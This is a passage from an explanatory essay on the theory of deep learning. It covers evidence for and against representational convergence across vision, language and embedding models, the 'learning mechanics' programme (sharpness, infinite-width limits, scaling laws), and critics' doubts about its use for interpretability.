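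Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models better. But the highest score between language and vision was only 0.16, which means that on average the two models shared fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. This is still well above chance, since two unrelated sets of vectors would score about 0.01 on the test's 1,024 items. The paper leaves open whether 0.16 is a strong match obscured by noise or a weak one.

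A score based on neighbours can also miss large differences. Suppose nine guests sit at three well-separated tables, three to a table. If we move the tables around the room, everyone's two nearest neighbours stay the same, but the distances between guests at different tables change. A local measure, which considers only the nearest neighbours, would rate the two layouts a perfect match, but a global measure, which compares all the distances, would not.

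The original evidence included global measures, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that these favour large models even when there is nothing to detect. When vectors have many dimensions compared with the number of test items, unrelated sets of vectors can look similar. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best pair. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole comparison many times, including the choice of the best layers. This gave a threshold T that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. If the original score S is above T, the corrected score is

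(S − T) / (1 − T)

and otherwise it is zero. For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

The team applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a common global measure of similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They consider it a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that matched in every distance would also share their neighbours.

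*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The local measure depended only on which items are close, while the global ones also depended on how far apart items are. The team therefore built a global measure that does not compare distances. For the nine guests, this amounts to joining everyone in each layout with eight strings of the least possible total length, then checking whether the two layouts join the same pairs. Two of the strings have to run between tables, so the result depends on the layout of the room. More capable models also became more alike on this measure. Both locally and globally, the trend weakened as the team required closer agreement about distances.

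The results also depend on the test items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used a million items instead of 1,024 and found a much weaker link between a model's language ability and its similarity to vision models. In a small set, the items closest to a dog may be other kinds of animal, but in a set of a million they are probably other dogs, so the larger test requires agreement about finer details. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. Still, text models and image models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind of data.

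### Translating between models

If two models arrange texts in nearly the same way, it should be possible to translate one model's vectors into the other's without knowing which vectors correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. They collected vectors for a million passages from one model and for a different million from another, then trained a translator without any matching pairs. They also trained a second network to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learned to produce vectors that this network classified as real. The training also pushed the translator to return roughly the original vector after translating it to the other model's space and back, and to keep the vectors of similar passages similar.

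To test the translator, the team compared each translated vector with 8,192 real ones and checked whether the closest came from the same passage. For translations from a model called Granite to one called GTR, it did 99% of the time, compared with almost never without translation. Successes among the three models based on BERT mean less, because their vectors were already so similar that matching them worked almost perfectly without a translator.

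The translators had trained on questions and Wikipedia answers, not on medical records. When they were tested on medical records, accuracy fell to 60% for translation from Granite to GTR. For translation from GTR to a model called E5, it fell from 84% to 1%. Even 1% is about 80 times better than guessing, and the drop may come from the translators' limited training rather than from differences between the models. Training was also unstable, so the team kept the best of several attempts. The results are still strong evidence that some quite different models arrange ordinary text in similar ways.

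They don't show that the models compute those arrangements by the same steps. Convergence would also help inspection at least as much as it would help theory. If the next model resembles the last one, researchers can expect to find the same things in it, even without knowing why they are there. A theory adds something only if it specifies the shared representation, as the formula for the idealised world does.

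### A physics of learning

Simon and colleagues count such similarities among five lines of evidence that a theory of deep learning is emerging. Another example is that image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. The other four lines are networks simple enough to solve exactly, such as deep linear networks; limits that simplify the mathematics, such as infinite width; simple laws found by measurement; and progress in separating the effects of settings such as the learning rate.

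They call the theory learning mechanics, and want it to predict coarse averages rather than particular circuits. One such quantity is sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. Suppose that the loss in this direction is ½sw², where s is the sharpness and w is the distance from the lowest point. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

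w(t+1) = (1 − ηs) w(t)

If the sharpness s exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the lowest point and ends up further away than before. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the limit is 20. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when each step uses all the training data, sharpness typically rises to about this limit and then stays near it. Theorists have since explained why it stops there, but not why it rises in realistic networks. Because the rule applies to many networks regardless of what they have learned, we can't use it to work out what any of them has learned.

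One of the best-understood limits is even less useful for interpretability. If a network becomes infinitely wide and its starting weights shrink with width at the usual rate, it can learn a task while its hidden activations barely change. Theorists can predict its errors accurately, but it learns no new features for them to predict. Networks do learn features if the last layer's starting weights shrink faster with width, and much recent theory concerns that case.

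There are large gaps even for coarse averages. As engineers make language models larger, the loss falls roughly as a power law,

L ∝ N^(−α)

where N is the number of weights. If α is 0.1, a model ten times larger has a 21% lower loss, and if α is 0.2, the loss is 37% lower. Similar laws hold for data and computing power. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no framework can yet reliably predict these exponents in advance across realistic settings, though they see recent progress. The superposition theory came close to the measured exponent for a model's width, but that is only one part of the problem.

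Jamie Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. Simon said in an interview with Imbue, the AI company where he is a research fellow, that quantum physics alone could hardly explain thought, but that explaining why neurons fire requires atomic physics. In the same way, learning mechanics might establish when features lie along single directions, or how circuits form during training. Simon and colleagues accept that it would be too low-level to explain what a feature means.

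### The case against

A frontier model learns from a vast amount of human writing, and its mechanisms depend on what that writing contains, from grammar to tax law to the plots of novels. Most of this content has no simple statistical summary like the one behind the circle of months, and a full description of the data might be almost as long as the data. Concepts can also be hard to define mathematically. Simon and colleagues themselves point out that nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why engineers train networks to do it. Without a mathematical definition of "dog", a theorist has no obvious way to derive the feature that represents dogs.

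Decades of theory have had little effect on how engineers build large models, which adds to these doubts. One critic wrote in an online review that learning mechanics has mostly explained phenomena researchers already knew about. Its best practical result is a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate as models grow, but the critic noted that people can also find such rules by experiment or from simple toy models. The toy models of superposition needed far less mathematics and, in the critic's view, have arguably been more productive, because they led to sparse autoencoders.

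Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has been successful only recently, that theorists can now test their ideas quickly on real networks, and that sciences often take decades to develop. They don't expect a full theory of language models soon, but think that theories of the parts can be useful before then. They also think people working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs than AI alone, which some people expect to solve the problem first, and that those who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. They agree that a theory of data is necessary, and suggest that networks may learn mostly from a small set of statistics that researchers could identify.

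Another reader argued instead that if such sophisticated theories of learning reveal so little about large models, the missing explanation is probably in the data. By a well-known theorem, no learning method beats any other on average over all possible tasks, so a model that generalises must be using structure that its tasks share. But researchers can't yet describe this structure well enough to make predictions. Writing code in Ruby is obviously more like writing it in Python than like designing a jet turbine, yet it isn't clear how anyone could derive this from the loss functions for the three tasks.

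The critic answered that the theorem makes the learner as important as the data, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data, and asked why a theory of data would be more useful than theories of learning have been. Successful predictions suggest that theorists need both kinds of theory. Word statistics explain why models arrange the months in a circle, but nobody could have predicted from the text alone the huge coordinates that training with Adam produces.

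### Which facts are within reach?

Suppose a company is about to train a new frontier model. Simon and colleagues would expect a mature theory to predict averages over its weights and activations, and eventually its scaling exponents. The critic accepts that theory may come to cover some important aspects of deep learning, so the two sides could agree on these predictions but disagree about how much they matter. If the Platonic or Aristotelian hypothesis is right, we could also predict roughly which sentences the model will place close together. With a good theory of data, we might predict how it will arrange families of concepts, as theorists have already done for calendar months and years.

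Neither Simon and colleagues nor the critic expects learning mechanics alone to identify a particular circuit, such as the attention heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to detect the end of a line. Simon and colleagues leave that work to interpretability research. The critic considers this inability a serious limitation, because a theory that can't identify the algorithms in a particular network can't be used to audit that network.
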